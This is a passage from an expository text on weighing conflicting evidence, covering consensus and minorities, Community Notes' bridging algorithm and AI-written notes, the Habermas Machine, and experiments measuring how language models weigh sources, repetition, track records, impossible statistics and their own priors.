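If the system recalculates a total or finds that the trial lasted two years instead of five, it gains evidence that does not depend on what most economists believe. But a system may know a principle and still fail to apply it, as GPT-5.5 did with the overlapping papers from one migraine trial.

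### Consensus, minorities and arguments

In Goldman's analysis, one good reason to side with a minority is that its members are more reliable or more independent. He says creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them, because he assumes creationists depend more on their opinion leaders. In the drug dispute, suppose every economist is right 70% of the time, but errors have a correlation of 0.5 among the 12 and only 0.05 among the five. The 12 then count as 1.85 independent sources and the five as 4.2, so the odds favour the minority by roughly seven to one. If both groups had the same correlation, the majority would be more likely to be right.

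A system might also side with a minority because it finds the minority's arguments better, but this is riskier. Suppose the consensus is right in 950 out of 1,000 disputes. After examining the arguments, the system rejects the consensus in 25 of the 50 disputes where the consensus is wrong, but also in 95 of the 950 where the consensus is right.

| | Consensus right | Consensus wrong |
|---|---|---|
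| System accepts the consensus | 855 | 25 |
| System rejects the consensus | 95 | 25 |

Of the system's 120 rejections, 25 are correct. If it always followed its own judgment, its accuracy would be 88%, compared with 95% if it always deferred to the consensus. To do better than deference, it would have to wrongly reject fewer than about 2.6% of correct consensus views.

The case for deference is strong when a field has a good record and its members check one another's work. US courts used a similar test. According to Goldman, the governing standard from 1923 to 1993 allowed courts to admit scientific testimony only if its underlying principle was generally accepted in its field. In 1993 the Supreme Court made general acceptance one of four factors, along with peer review and publication. Deference also reduces the influence of a source whose main strength is persuasive writing.

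Deferring to experts passes on any errors they share, and it can also weaken the consensus it relies on. Elga mentions the worry that people who defer to their peers' combined opinion will avoid thinking a question through themselves. If experts rely on AI systems that defer to experts, a view can gain supporters without new evidence, as in an information cascade.

The system can give some weight to its own reading of the arguments while still largely deferring to the experts. In the example with 1,000 disputes, the consensus is right in 95 of the 120 cases that the system rejects, so an objection should lower the system's confidence in the consensus from 95% to 79%. The consensus remains the more likely answer, but the drop is substantial, and the flaw the system found may be worth showing to an expert.

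## Looking for agreement across opposed groups

Experts can agree because they all learned the same mistaken model, and political allies because a claim suits them. One way to address this is to look for claims accepted by people who usually disagree. Suppose the claim is that the British regulars fired first at Lexington. The figures below are invented, but they reflect each side's interest in blaming the other.

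| Witness | Says yes if the claim is true | Says yes if it is false | Effect of a yes on the odds | Effect of a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Militiaman | 95% | 80% | × 1.2 | × 0.25 |
| British officer | 30% | 2% | × 15 | × 0.71 |

If the claim starts at even odds and ten militiamen independently say yes, it is 85% likely to be true. If one militiaman and one officer say yes, it is 95% likely. Nearly all of the increase from even odds to 95% comes from the officer's answer, because it goes against his own side's interest.

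Without ground truth, this method relies on the assumption that the two camps are biased in different directions, so that people in at least one of them would rarely affirm the claim if it were false. If a false rumour had also convinced some of the officers, so that 25% of them would say yes even if the claim were false, an officer's yes would multiply the odds that the claim is true by only 1.2. Agreement between the camps would then be little stronger evidence than agreement within one of them.

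### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes, a program on the social network X, applies this idea to millions of ratings. Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. According to X, a note appears publicly if enough contributors from different points of view rate it helpful.

The program began in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first it recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were helpful, a rule that a large or well-organised camp could exploit. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, replaced this rule with a model that predicts each rating:

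predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The overall average is μ, and iᵤ is the rater's leniency, which is included because some people rate almost everything as helpful. The positions of the rater and the note on a learned axis of disagreement are fᵤ and fₙ. Their product is positive when rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, iₙ, is the support that leniency and position can't explain, and the algorithm treats it as the note's quality.

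The algorithm searches for the values that best predict all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. People who tend to rate notes alike end up near each other on the axis, even though the algorithm has no labels for who is on the left or the right. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that the axis closely matches political ideology. The model doesn't identify which end of the axis is which, but swapping the ends leaves every note's quality the same.

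The project's documentation has long set the usual threshold for showing a note at a quality of 0.40. Suppose the general average is also 0.40, all raters are equally lenient, and camps A and B have positions of 1 and −1. Two notes each get 100 ratings:

| | Note 1 | Note 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from camp A | 90 of 90 | 45 of 50 |
| Helpful ratings from camp B | 1 of 10 | 40 of 50 |
| Total support | 91% | 85% |
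| Note's position | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Note's quality | 0.15 | 0.45 |

For Note 1, the model predicts 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.45 = 1 for camp A and 0.40 + 0.15 − 0.45 = 0.10 for camp B, which matches the ratings. Note 1 has more total support, but X would show only Note 2. When the two camps are equally far from the centre, quality is the average of their approval rates minus the general average, so camp A's larger share of the raters (90 of 100) doesn't raise Note 1's quality.

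The table leaves out the penalty on large values, which holds down the quality scores of notes with few ratings. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) shows that a note's quality is roughly the sum of its ratings, after subtracting the other terms from each, divided by the number of ratings plus a constant. If the constant is 5, Note 2 has a quality of 0.43 after 100 ratings but would have had only 0.30 after ten with the same level of support.

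Community Notes' documentation, *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), describes several versions of the model, which use ratings from different regions or topics. The main version runs twice, and the second run includes only raters with a record of recognising notes that bridge perspectives. A note also faces a higher threshold, or can't appear, if the tag "Incorrect" is surprisingly popular among raters not expected to use it. This resembles the surprisingly popular answer, except that the expectation comes from the model instead of the raters. A note counts as unhelpful if at least three raters on each side have rated it, each side's average is at most 0.4, and the mean of the two averages is at most 0.3.

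### Accuracy, influence and delay

Evidence on the accuracy of the notes is encouraging but narrow. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Matthew Allen and co-authors examined notes about COVID-19 vaccines and found that 97% were entirely accurate. A checker can consult a large medical literature on vaccines, so the result is weaker evidence about notes on breaking news, where the checker may know no more than the raters.

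Wojcik and colleagues tested whether notes inform people. They showed randomly chosen survey participants a post with or without a note and asked whether they agreed with statements summarising the post's claims. Notes chosen by the algorithm reduced agreement with potentially misleading claims by about as much as journalists' fact-checks do in other studies. But lower agreement is an improvement only if the claim is misleading, so this test still depends on somebody's judgment of the facts.

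Notes also affect what people share. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Isaac Slaughter and co-authors, which estimated that posts received 46% fewer reposts after a note appeared than they would have without one. Another study, by Yuwei Chuai and co-authors, found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author deleted the post. These figures measure the notes' influence rather than their accuracy, and a persuasive but mistaken note might have a similar effect.

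Most proposed notes are never shown to readers. Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* reports that 10.9% are visible on X. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has a similar program that had published 6% of 15,000 notes by September 2025, according to Dataconomy's *Meta expands Community Notes with user alerts* (2025). Some of the unpublished notes are bad or unnecessary, but many just have too few ratings. On X, a note needs about ten ratings in practice before it can appear, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of undecided notes had fewer.

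Requiring agreement also delays notes. An analysis in public comments to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found that notes on X appear too slowly. According to the comments, such criticism led X to announce a trial of a new scoring method in November 2025. Some of the delay is deliberate. According to Community Notes, every note waits at least 30 minutes for more ratings, and the system can hold a note for up to three hours if a second model predicts that it will not keep its Helpful status. These waits reduce the number of notes that appear briefly and then vanish, but a false post can spread widely in three hours.

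### Organised rating campaigns

A group that can't get its own notes shown may still be able to block other people's. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a note that corrected a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note reached Helpful status in about three hours. A Telegram channel then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate it unhelpful. The note lost its Helpful status about a day later, though the timing doesn't prove that the appeal was the cause. The Tow Center, a journalism research group, found at least 20 similar appeals by that channel and another.

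In May 2025, X began excluding ratings with unusual correlations when deciding whether a note is helpful, according to BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025). This is a form of the copy detection described earlier, and it has the same weakness against people who coordinate loosely.

Goyal and colleagues also point out that a new partisan account looks like a neutral judge, because the model places new raters at zero on the axis until they have rated enough notes. They further object that the basic formula gives every rater equal influence on quality once it has allowed for leniency and position. Their alternative first removes the part of each rating that the rater's position explains. It then estimates how closely the remainder follows the quality scores that emerge from everyone's ratings, and gives more influence to raters who follow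 them closely. Ordinary methods of estimating reliability from agreement lack the first step, so they would reward a loyal partisan for being consistent.

They tested the method on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, adding simulated attacks. In the largest attack, about 7,800 raters gave the lowest rating to highly rated notes from the other side. The target notes' scores typically moved by 0.57 standard deviations under the basic formula and 0.48 under the new method. This is a modest improvement, though the test left out X's other defences. The new method also needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to come equally close to its own later estimates. That measures how quickly the scores settle, not whether they are right.

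### Notes written by AI

X has allowed AI systems to propose notes since September 2025. A few months earlier, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had set out the arrangement, in which both people and language models can write notes but only people rate them. Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes at SpaceXAI, report that the daily number of Helpful notes has since risen by 86%.

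Most AI notes come from the company's own system, the Community Writer. It works in five steps:

1. Collect posts that users have questioned, for example by requesting a note.
2. Predict which posts are likely to receive a Helpful note.
3. Search the web and X, and draft notes with two versions of the company's Grok model.
4. Discard drafts that other models expect raters to reject.
5. Watch the incoming ratings and delete notes that are doing badly, in some cases after only three ratings.

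In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of Helpful ones, while using 22% of all ratings. Among posts that had a Helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people. X limits how many notes an AI writer can submit based on its hit rate, which is its Helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, as a share of its notes. A writer with a 10% hit rate may submit 50 notes a day, and one with a 20% hit rate may submit 500.

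Li and Bakker, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Only 13% of the AI notes reached Helpful status, compared with 18% of the human ones. But AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and received fewer ratings, with a median of 22 against 51 for human notes.

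In individual ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, but the estimated gap was only about 0.01 for right-leaning raters. When Li and Bakker recalculated quality using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. Raters' tags suggest they found the AI notes more neutral and better sourced.

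These results show that AI can write notes that people with different politics accept, but neither study checked whether the notes were true. The difference between approval and accuracy matters more as AI writers get better at predicting approval. The Community Writer learned partly from what raters had found helpful before, and this kind of training rewards choosing a mild, well-sourced point over a more important one that would anger one side. The system also deletes some notes early, which could remove an accurate note before the people who would have supported it have seen it.

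*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes Collaborative Notes, a feature X introduced in February 2026 in which Grok drafts a note and then revises it in response to ratings and suggestions. A contributor who has helped shape a note is no longer an outside judge of it, so their high rating may deserve less weight.

### The Habermas Machine

Community Notes selects from existing statements. The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, instead writes statements that a divided group might accept. Participants first give their opinions on a social or political question. One language model drafts possible group statements, and a second predicts how strongly each participant would endorse them. Participants then criticise the leading draft, and the system revises it in response.

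In a large study in the United Kingdom, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators more than 56% of the time. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) adds that the machine incorporated dissenting views rather than just siding with the majority. But a preferred statement isn't necessarily better informed. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine does not inform participants and assumes that they already know the subject.

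Later work is more precise about what such agreement means. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines common ground as what participants accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. Such agreement is useful for negotiation but weak as testimony. Captain Parker and Major Pitcairn could both have signed a true statement that shots were fired at Lexington and eight militiamen died, but it would have left out who fired first. Critics have also questioned whether consensus is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with Jürgen Habermas's own theory, which does not make it the purpose of deliberation.

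Other systems keep the disagreement visible. Polis, an older online tool, groups participants by how they vote on one another's statements and highlights the statements that every group supports. *Habermolt* (2026) goes further than the Habermas Machine by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because people have limited time to read and reply. This is a drawback for weighing testimony, because a representative can only infer what its user would say. Agreement between opponents' representatives therefore adds no evidence beyond what the two users already had.

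### When one camp rejects the truth

Requiring support from both sides gives each side a veto. Suppose a note is accurate, but its conclusion embarrasses camp B. If 95% of camp A and 25% of camp B rate it as helpful, its quality, calculated as in the earlier example, is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, half the quality required for it to be shown. A false note that flatters camp A could get the same ratings, so the algorithm can't distinguish the two notes and shows neither.

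This happens most often on the most divisive questions. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings and compared them with data on political positions in 13 countries. They conclude that the shortage of notes on polarising content follows from the design. Lowering the threshold would increase the number of accurate notes shown on such content, but also the number of partisan ones.

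An AI system that uses Community Notes as evidence should therefore treat X's decision to show a note as strong evidence that the note is accurate, and the lack of such a decision as almost no evidence against it. Suppose half of all proposed notes are accurate, and X shows 20% of the accurate ones and 2% of the others. It would then show 11% of notes overall, which is close to the real share. A shown note would be 91% likely to be accurate, and one that X hasn't shown would still be 45% likely to be.

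The veto is also hard to justify when one camp knows much more than the other. If camp A is right about a certain kind of claim 90% of the time and camp B only 55%, their log-odds weights are 2.20 and 0.20. When they disagree, the claim that A supports is about 88% likely to be true, assuming independent errors and even prior odds. A rule that requires both camps to agree would discard that information. But someone has to establish that A is more reliable, and in a political dispute each camp will claim to be the more reliable one.

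### When both camps are wrong

The method is no better than a majority vote at filtering out errors that both camps share. People on the left and right are about equally likely to mistakenly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, so the axis of disagreement would explain none of their agreement and the model would count it all as quality.

Camps can also disagree about one thing and share a bias about another. Two London newspapers with opposite politics in 1775, for example, could both have trusted the officers' account of Lexington. Goyal and colleagues defend using a single axis by noting that one dimension explains over 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress, but a single axis can miss a bias that both camps share. The system has to choose the division that matches the suspected bias. For a dispute between countries, the useful comparison is between sources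 in different countries, and for a dispute about a drug it may be between researchers with and without industry funding.

Both sides may genuinely approve of a note for reasons other than its truth. Raters judge whether a note is helpful, which depends partly on its tone and clarity. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that people may reject an accurate note because it sounds combative, and that a poorly sourced note can appeal to readers' existing assumptions. Broad approval is more likely when a note is true, but also when it says very little.

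An AI system with only a few documents can't learn from past ratings how people divide into opposing groups. It can still consider which side each author is on and whether the claim helps that side, as it would with a company-funded drug study. The system should check the author's affiliation first, because someone who wants to discredit a side may pose as one of its members and make a false admission.

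## How language models weigh conflicting sources

A developer can program any of the methods described so far, but an AI system built on a language model often reads the documents and writes an answer without calculating a weight for each source. Researchers can still measure how much a source influences the answer by changing one feature of the documents, such as who wrote them, and seeing how much the answer changes.

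### Which sources models favour

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters weigh conflicting sources. They used invented people, buildings and products, so the models could not rely on facts learned in training. In each of 7,440 conflicts, the model saw two tables that differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and had to choose between them. They first recorded the probability the model gave each answer with no sources named. They then attributed the tables to invented sources and recorded how far the probabilities moved. They showed every pair in both orders, because models often favour an answer for its position.

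The models mostly favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Every model also favoured a named source over a table marked "No source available", and favoured popular newspapers and accounts over less popular ones. Academic titles, age and gender made little difference.

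Such a ranking is a default estimate of reliability for when a system has no other information about a source. It makes sense for facts that agencies record, such as dates of birth, but it can't allow for differences between topics. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible about atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper Pravda. A rule that ranks newspapers above individuals would get this case wrong.

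Developers can't reliably learn how a model ranks sources by asking it. The researchers also asked each model directly which of two sources was more credible, which gave 195 comparisons between stated and actual preferences. The stated preference was in the same direction as the actual one but stronger in 139 comparisons, and in the opposite direction in 38.

### Repetition against a second source

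The same researchers tested whether having more sources on one side could overcome the ranking. They set a government agency against social media users under three conditions that separated the effect of an extra source from the effect of extra text.

| Condition | Tables on the social media side | Average change in preference |
|---|---|---|
| Two-table majority | The same table twice, from two users | 33.9 points |
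| One-table majority | One table, naming two users | 6.2 points |
| Repetition | The same table twice, from one user | 30.0 points |

All 13 models switched to the social media answer whenever the table appeared twice, but they stayed with the government's answer when a single table named both users.

Bayes' rule gives a very different result. Suppose the agency has a reliability of 0.9, each user has a reliability of 0.6, and the prior odds are even. If one user contradicts the agency, the agency's version is 86% likely to be right. A second, independent user who agrees with the first lowers this to 80%, regardless of how many tables their reports occupy. If the first user's report is repeated instead, the probability stays at 86%. The models therefore responded strongly to a copy that added no evidence, but only weakly to a second user whose report took up no extra space. This resembles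 the illusory truth effect in people and fits the earlier finding that splitting one document into several records raises its influence.

Telling the models to ignore repetition helped only a little. The researchers told them to assess the credibility of the sources on each side and added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This moved the answers back towards the more credible source, but usually not far enough to restore the original ranking.

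Training worked better. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, on pairs of prompts that were identical except that one repeated a table. They trained it to answer the repeated version as the original model had answered the unrepeated one. They also applied a smaller penalty for changing its answers when nothing was repeated. Combined with a prompt to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to 9.6, or by 79.2%, in conflicts between a government source and an unnamed one. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The only sources in the training data were newspapers and private individuals, so the improvement carried over to new kinds of source.

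It is less clear whether the method would help with real documents. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicates would also have worked in their experiment, because the repeated tables were identical. The training examples also repeated tables but never added a second source with its own evidence. A model trained this way may learn to ignore repeated content without learning when agreement between sources should count as evidence.

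### How often models decline to choose

With no sources named, nothing in these conflicts favours either answer, so the right response is that the question can't be answered. When the researchers added this option, seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability of less than 3%. The highest figure was 59%, for Qwen2.5-32B, followed by 46% for Qwen2.5-14B and 44% for Llama-3.1-70B.

Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since OLMo-2-32B gave the option only 0.2%. Naming the sources had no consistent effect. It raised the figure to 56% for Qwen2.5-14B and lowered it to 46% for Qwen2.5-32B. Some decrease would be reasonable, because a conflict between an agency and an anonymous account is easier to settle than one between two unlabelled tables.

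The models in this test date from 2024 and 2025 and had to answer without first writing out their reasoning, so current systems may abstain more often. The result still shows that a model may not abstain even when given the option.

### Recognising the better source and following it

A source's type is a crude guide to its reliability, and its track record is usually a better one. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested whether models use track records when these are available. In one of their 500 invented cases, two observers disagree about whether a reference binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. Later checks had confirmed seven of one observer's last eight reports, but only four of the other's.

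The researchers asked each of 13 models, in separate requests, which observer had the better record and which location had better support. They then swapped the two records and left everything else the same. A model that always sides with the observer with the better record changes its choice every time, which gives a swap effect of 100 percentage points, while a model that ignores the records has a swap effect of zero. The table shows results for seven of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled cases. The last two columns cover separate tests of independence and text order.

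| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping records | Effect of separate origins | Effect of text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 42.3 | −0.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 35.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 27.0 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 75.0 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 | 26.0 | −28.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 58.7 | −43.7 |
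| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 20.0 | −8.2 |

All seven models could identify the better record, but their choices ranged from depending on it completely to ignoring it. Occasional failures to identify the better record don't explain the low figures. When the researchers counted only cases in which Qwen3.5-27B had identified the better observer both before and after the swap, the effect was still 0.7 points.

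These choices have no marked right answer, so a swap effect of 100 is not a perfect score. The cases also include a trusted record of where the binder was earlier in the day, and readers could reasonably differ on how much weight to give it when the question is about a later time. If the two reports were the only evidence, the observer with the better track record should be believed. With a prior equivalent to one right and one wrong answer, seven correct answers out of eight give a reliability of 0.8, and four out of eight give 0.5. A source with a reliability of 0.5 adds nothing, so the other observer's claim is 80% likely to be true. Swapping the track records would then reverse the best choice every time, as it reversed GPT-6 Sol's choices.

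A forced choice can also hide a change in confidence. If swapping the records lowered a model's probability for the upper cabinet from 90% to 60%, its choice would stay the same and the test would record no effect.

The comparison between models is also weaker because Zhang and colleagues ran the open models, including all the Qwen models, without written reasoning, but ran the commercial ones with their providers' settings. This may account for part of the gap between GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B. It less easily explains the gap between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.4, since both ran with OpenAI's settings.

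The high recognition scores come from cases in which one observer had the better record, so they don't measure whether a model can recognise equal records. When both observers had been right seven times out of eight, Qwen3.5-27B never recognised that their records were equal, GPT-5.4 did so only 4% of the time, and Grok 4.3 did so every time. A model that wrongly judges one of two equal sources to be better may treat a balanced conflict as settled.

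### Making models use what they recognise

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to make three Qwen models use the records. They added text just before the final question and measured the swap effect again, this time on all 500 cases.

| Added text | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| The relevant facts again, as prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
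| The same facts, organised by source | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Organised facts and a general rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The rule was to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when events occurred. It did not specify which claim to choose. In the two larger models, repeating the facts helped, organising them added little, and the rule made the largest difference. The smaller model ignored the records throughout, although the rule made it respond more to whether reports had separate origins.

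Prompting worked better here than it did with the instruction to ignore repetition. The two experiments used different models and measured different things, but they also gave the model different information. The rule followed a list of each source's record and the origin of each report, whereas the instruction about repetition left the model to work out which tables repeated each other.

### Independence, timing and text order

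In the test of separate origins, two speakers reported the same thing, and the researchers varied whether their reports came from one original observation or two separate ones. Separate origins raised support for the claim by 20 to 75 points in all seven models in the table. Repeating the same report had little effect on any of them except Claude Opus 4.7, which moved 17 points towards the repeated claim, and GPT-6 Sol, which moved 23 points away from it.

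These results look better than those of Schuster and colleagues, whose models moved 30 points when one user's table appeared twice. One likely reason is that these cases give the source of every message, while the earlier test left the models to judge what a repeated table meant. Real documents seldom give this information, so a model that responds to independence when it is stated may still miss it elsewhere, as GPT-5.5 did with overlapping papers from one clinical trial.

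The weight a model gives to independence also depends on how the question is set up, so no single number can measure it. In a second test that varied independence together with track records and evidence quality, separate origins moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 0.7 points, compared with 42.3 in the simpler test. For Claude Opus 4.7, the effect rose from 27 points in the simpler test to 55 in the second.

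Text order is easier to judge, because moving a paragraph adds no evidence and should have no effect. In the table, a positive figure means that a model favoured the report it read first, and a negative figure means that it favoured the last. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7 scored close to zero. Qwen3.5-27B chose a claim 44 points less often when the report making it came first. InternVL3.5-14B, another open model, favoured the first report by 39 points.

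The researchers also varied when the reported events took place, which matters because a binder can move. If a trusted record covers ten o'clock, a report about noon should normally count for more than one about eight o'clock. GPT-6 Sol almost always changed its choice with the timing, a shift of 99.8 points, while Claude Opus 4.7 shifted by only 25 points. Every model in the table answered correctly at least 96% of the time when a trusted record stated the final location outright, and the differences between them appeared only when they had to weigh the evidence.

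### Impossible statistics

A source can also seem reliable because of how it writes. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models workplace chats in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. An analyst gave one figure, and the model then made its own estimate. The researchers measured the analyst's influence as

influence = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's estimate − average of the others).

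An influence of 0 means that the model followed the others, and 1 means that it followed the analyst.

In one version, the analyst described a sensible analysis of 2,400 accounts and reported that 75% of customers stayed, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. A sample of that size gives an interval of about 73.3% to 76.7%, so the reported interval is more than 50 times too narrow. Other versions had a valid interval or no statistics. The researchers made similar changes to chats about the return on advertising and the spread of a disease.

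When the analyst was alone in disagreeing, adding valid statistics to the description of the method increased the analyst's influence. Adding impossible statistics produced about 74% of that increase. Even if a reader took an impossible interval for a typing error in an otherwise sound analysis, that would not justify the increase. The reader might still use the estimate, but would have no reason to give it more weight than if the analyst had left out the interval.

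The average combines very different results for different subjects. Pradhan and Goley also calculated the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, across all combinations of agreement and disagreement. In the customer chats, the analyst's share with Claude Opus 4.5 was 60% with no statistics, 60% with impossible ones, and 72% with valid ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 showed almost the same pattern. In the advertising and disease chats, the analyst's share was at least as high with impossible statistics as with valid ones for all six models.

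The flaws in those two subjects are harder to spot. In the advertising test, the analyst compared 14 regions, which can be divided into two equal groups in only 3,432 ways. The method therefore can't produce a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003, but the analyst reported 0.00003. When the models reviewed the analyst's message by itself, they identified this flaw at most 23% of the time, so many of them may not have known about it.

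With the disease data, the analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between two measures too noisy to match so closely. The models seemed able to detect this flaw, since five of the six identified it in at least 75% of reviews. Yet the same figure gained the analyst influence in the chats. The review prompt also led the models to criticise every valid claim, so the researchers counted a flaw as identified only if the model named the right one.

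Some models noticed a flaw in the chat and followed the analyst anyway. In one customer chat, the analyst said 49% and the others averaged about 82%. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the impossible interval in the chat was suspicious, but then planned to estimate 52% to 55%, which gave the analyst an influence of at least 0.8. Across the customer chats, it questioned the interval 29% of the time and still endorsed the analyst in about half of those cases.

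Technical descriptions of a method that did not suit the task had hardly any influence on the models. Disclosing a conflict of interest also had little effect. It changed influence by an average of 0.018, while describing a sound method with valid statistics changed it by 0.445. But the disclosures were passing remarks, such as that a bank's analyst had priced the company's previous funding round, and a human reader might have missed them too.

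### Warnings about bad evidence

Pradhan and Goley also tested whether warnings would help. A general request to think critically made almost no difference. Telling the models to verify that each source's statistics were consistent reduced the influence of impossible statistics, but also of valid ones, in all six models.

The strongest warning was a checklist that described the kinds of flaw in the experiment. The table shows the analyst's influence with and without the checklist.

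| Model | Impossible statistics, no warning | Valid statistics, no warning | Impossible statistics, checklist | Valid statistics, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

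Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces blanket scepticism, because no model became warier of impossible statistics without also becoming warier of valid ones. Their figures are a little more encouraging, since the gap between valid and impossible statistics widened in every model, from 0.01 to 0.22 for Opus 4.5, for example. The checklist therefore helped the models tell the two apart, but it also lowered the influence of valid statistics in three models and raised that of impossible ones in two. The researchers also point out that the checklist is unrealistic, because whoever writes it has to know in advance what kinds of flaw to expect.

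### When reports contradict what the model already believes

Most of these experiments used invented facts so that the model could not rely on its own knowledge. In ordinary use, a model often already has an answer before it reads any documents. Its stored knowledge then acts like the prior that Bayes' rule combines with the reports.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how much this prior counts. One of their examples is the sum 4 × 28 + 15. The answer is 127, but a calculator reports 137. For two competing answers, their model of the process is

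log-odds after the report = w × log-odds before + effect of the report,

where w is the weight of the model's initial answer. Bayes' rule requires w = 1. In all nine models they tested on arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65.

A weight this low can reverse a decision. Suppose a model initially gives 127 a probability of 90% and 137 a probability of 10%, and the calculator's report is four times as likely if 137 is right. Under Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of 127 fall from 9 to 2.25, so it is still 69% likely. With w = 0.4, the initial odds are reduced to 9⁰·⁴, or 2.4. The report lowers them to 0.6, so 127 is only 38% likely and the model chooses the calculator's wrong answer, 137.

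A weight below 1 isn't always harmful, since it can correct for a model's overconfidence. Adopting an answer that the model can tell is wrong is harder to defend. When Kawada and Kellis asked models to check invalid answers to logic problems, the models correctly rejected them, but they adopted 93% to 100% of the same answers when these were presented as outside evidence. On scientific problems, the rate reached 99.4%. Models likewise failed to act on judgments they could make about track records and impossible statistics.

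A report was more persuasive if its answer already seemed plausible to the model. This is partly what Bayes' rule recommends, but it makes the model especially vulnerable to mistakes it tends to make itself. If a document contains one of these mistakes, it will match what the model already believes, and the mistake will go uncorrected. Documents written by similar models may often contain such mistakes.

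The same report can also help one model and harm another. If a source is right 80% of the time, a model that is right 60% of the time on its own becomes more accurate by always following it, while one that is right 95% of the time becomes less accurate. Kawada and Kellis found this reversal in their experiments. A developer therefore can't choose how much a system should defer to its sources without knowing how good the system is at the task.

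### The user's opinion

A user's stated opinion is another report in the conflict. It deserves weight if the user has evidence that the documents lack, for example because they were there, but not if the user has only read the same documents.

Models sometimes change their answers without any new evidence, as SmolLM3-3B did before its training with the truth serum. But a user does not always have more influence than other sources. In Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic tests, the model gave its initial answer more weight when a conflicting value came from a user's sentence than when the same value came from a tool. This is sensible for arithmetic, where a calculator is usually more reliable than a person.

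In the workplace chats, the rank of the person who asked for the estimate had little effect. Pradhan and Goley sometimes presented this person as a senior figure preparing for an important meeting, and sometimes as an ordinary colleague. The analyst's influence was the same on average, and changed by no more than 0.013 in any model.

### What reasoning changes

Many models can reason in writing before they answer, which can correct how they weigh evidence if the reasoning includes the right calculation. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave models 64 tosses of a biased coin, either listed one by one or summarised as counts. They then added 16 new tosses and measured how much influence the old ones still had. An ideal observer would give the old tosses four times the influence of the new ones, whether listed or summarised.

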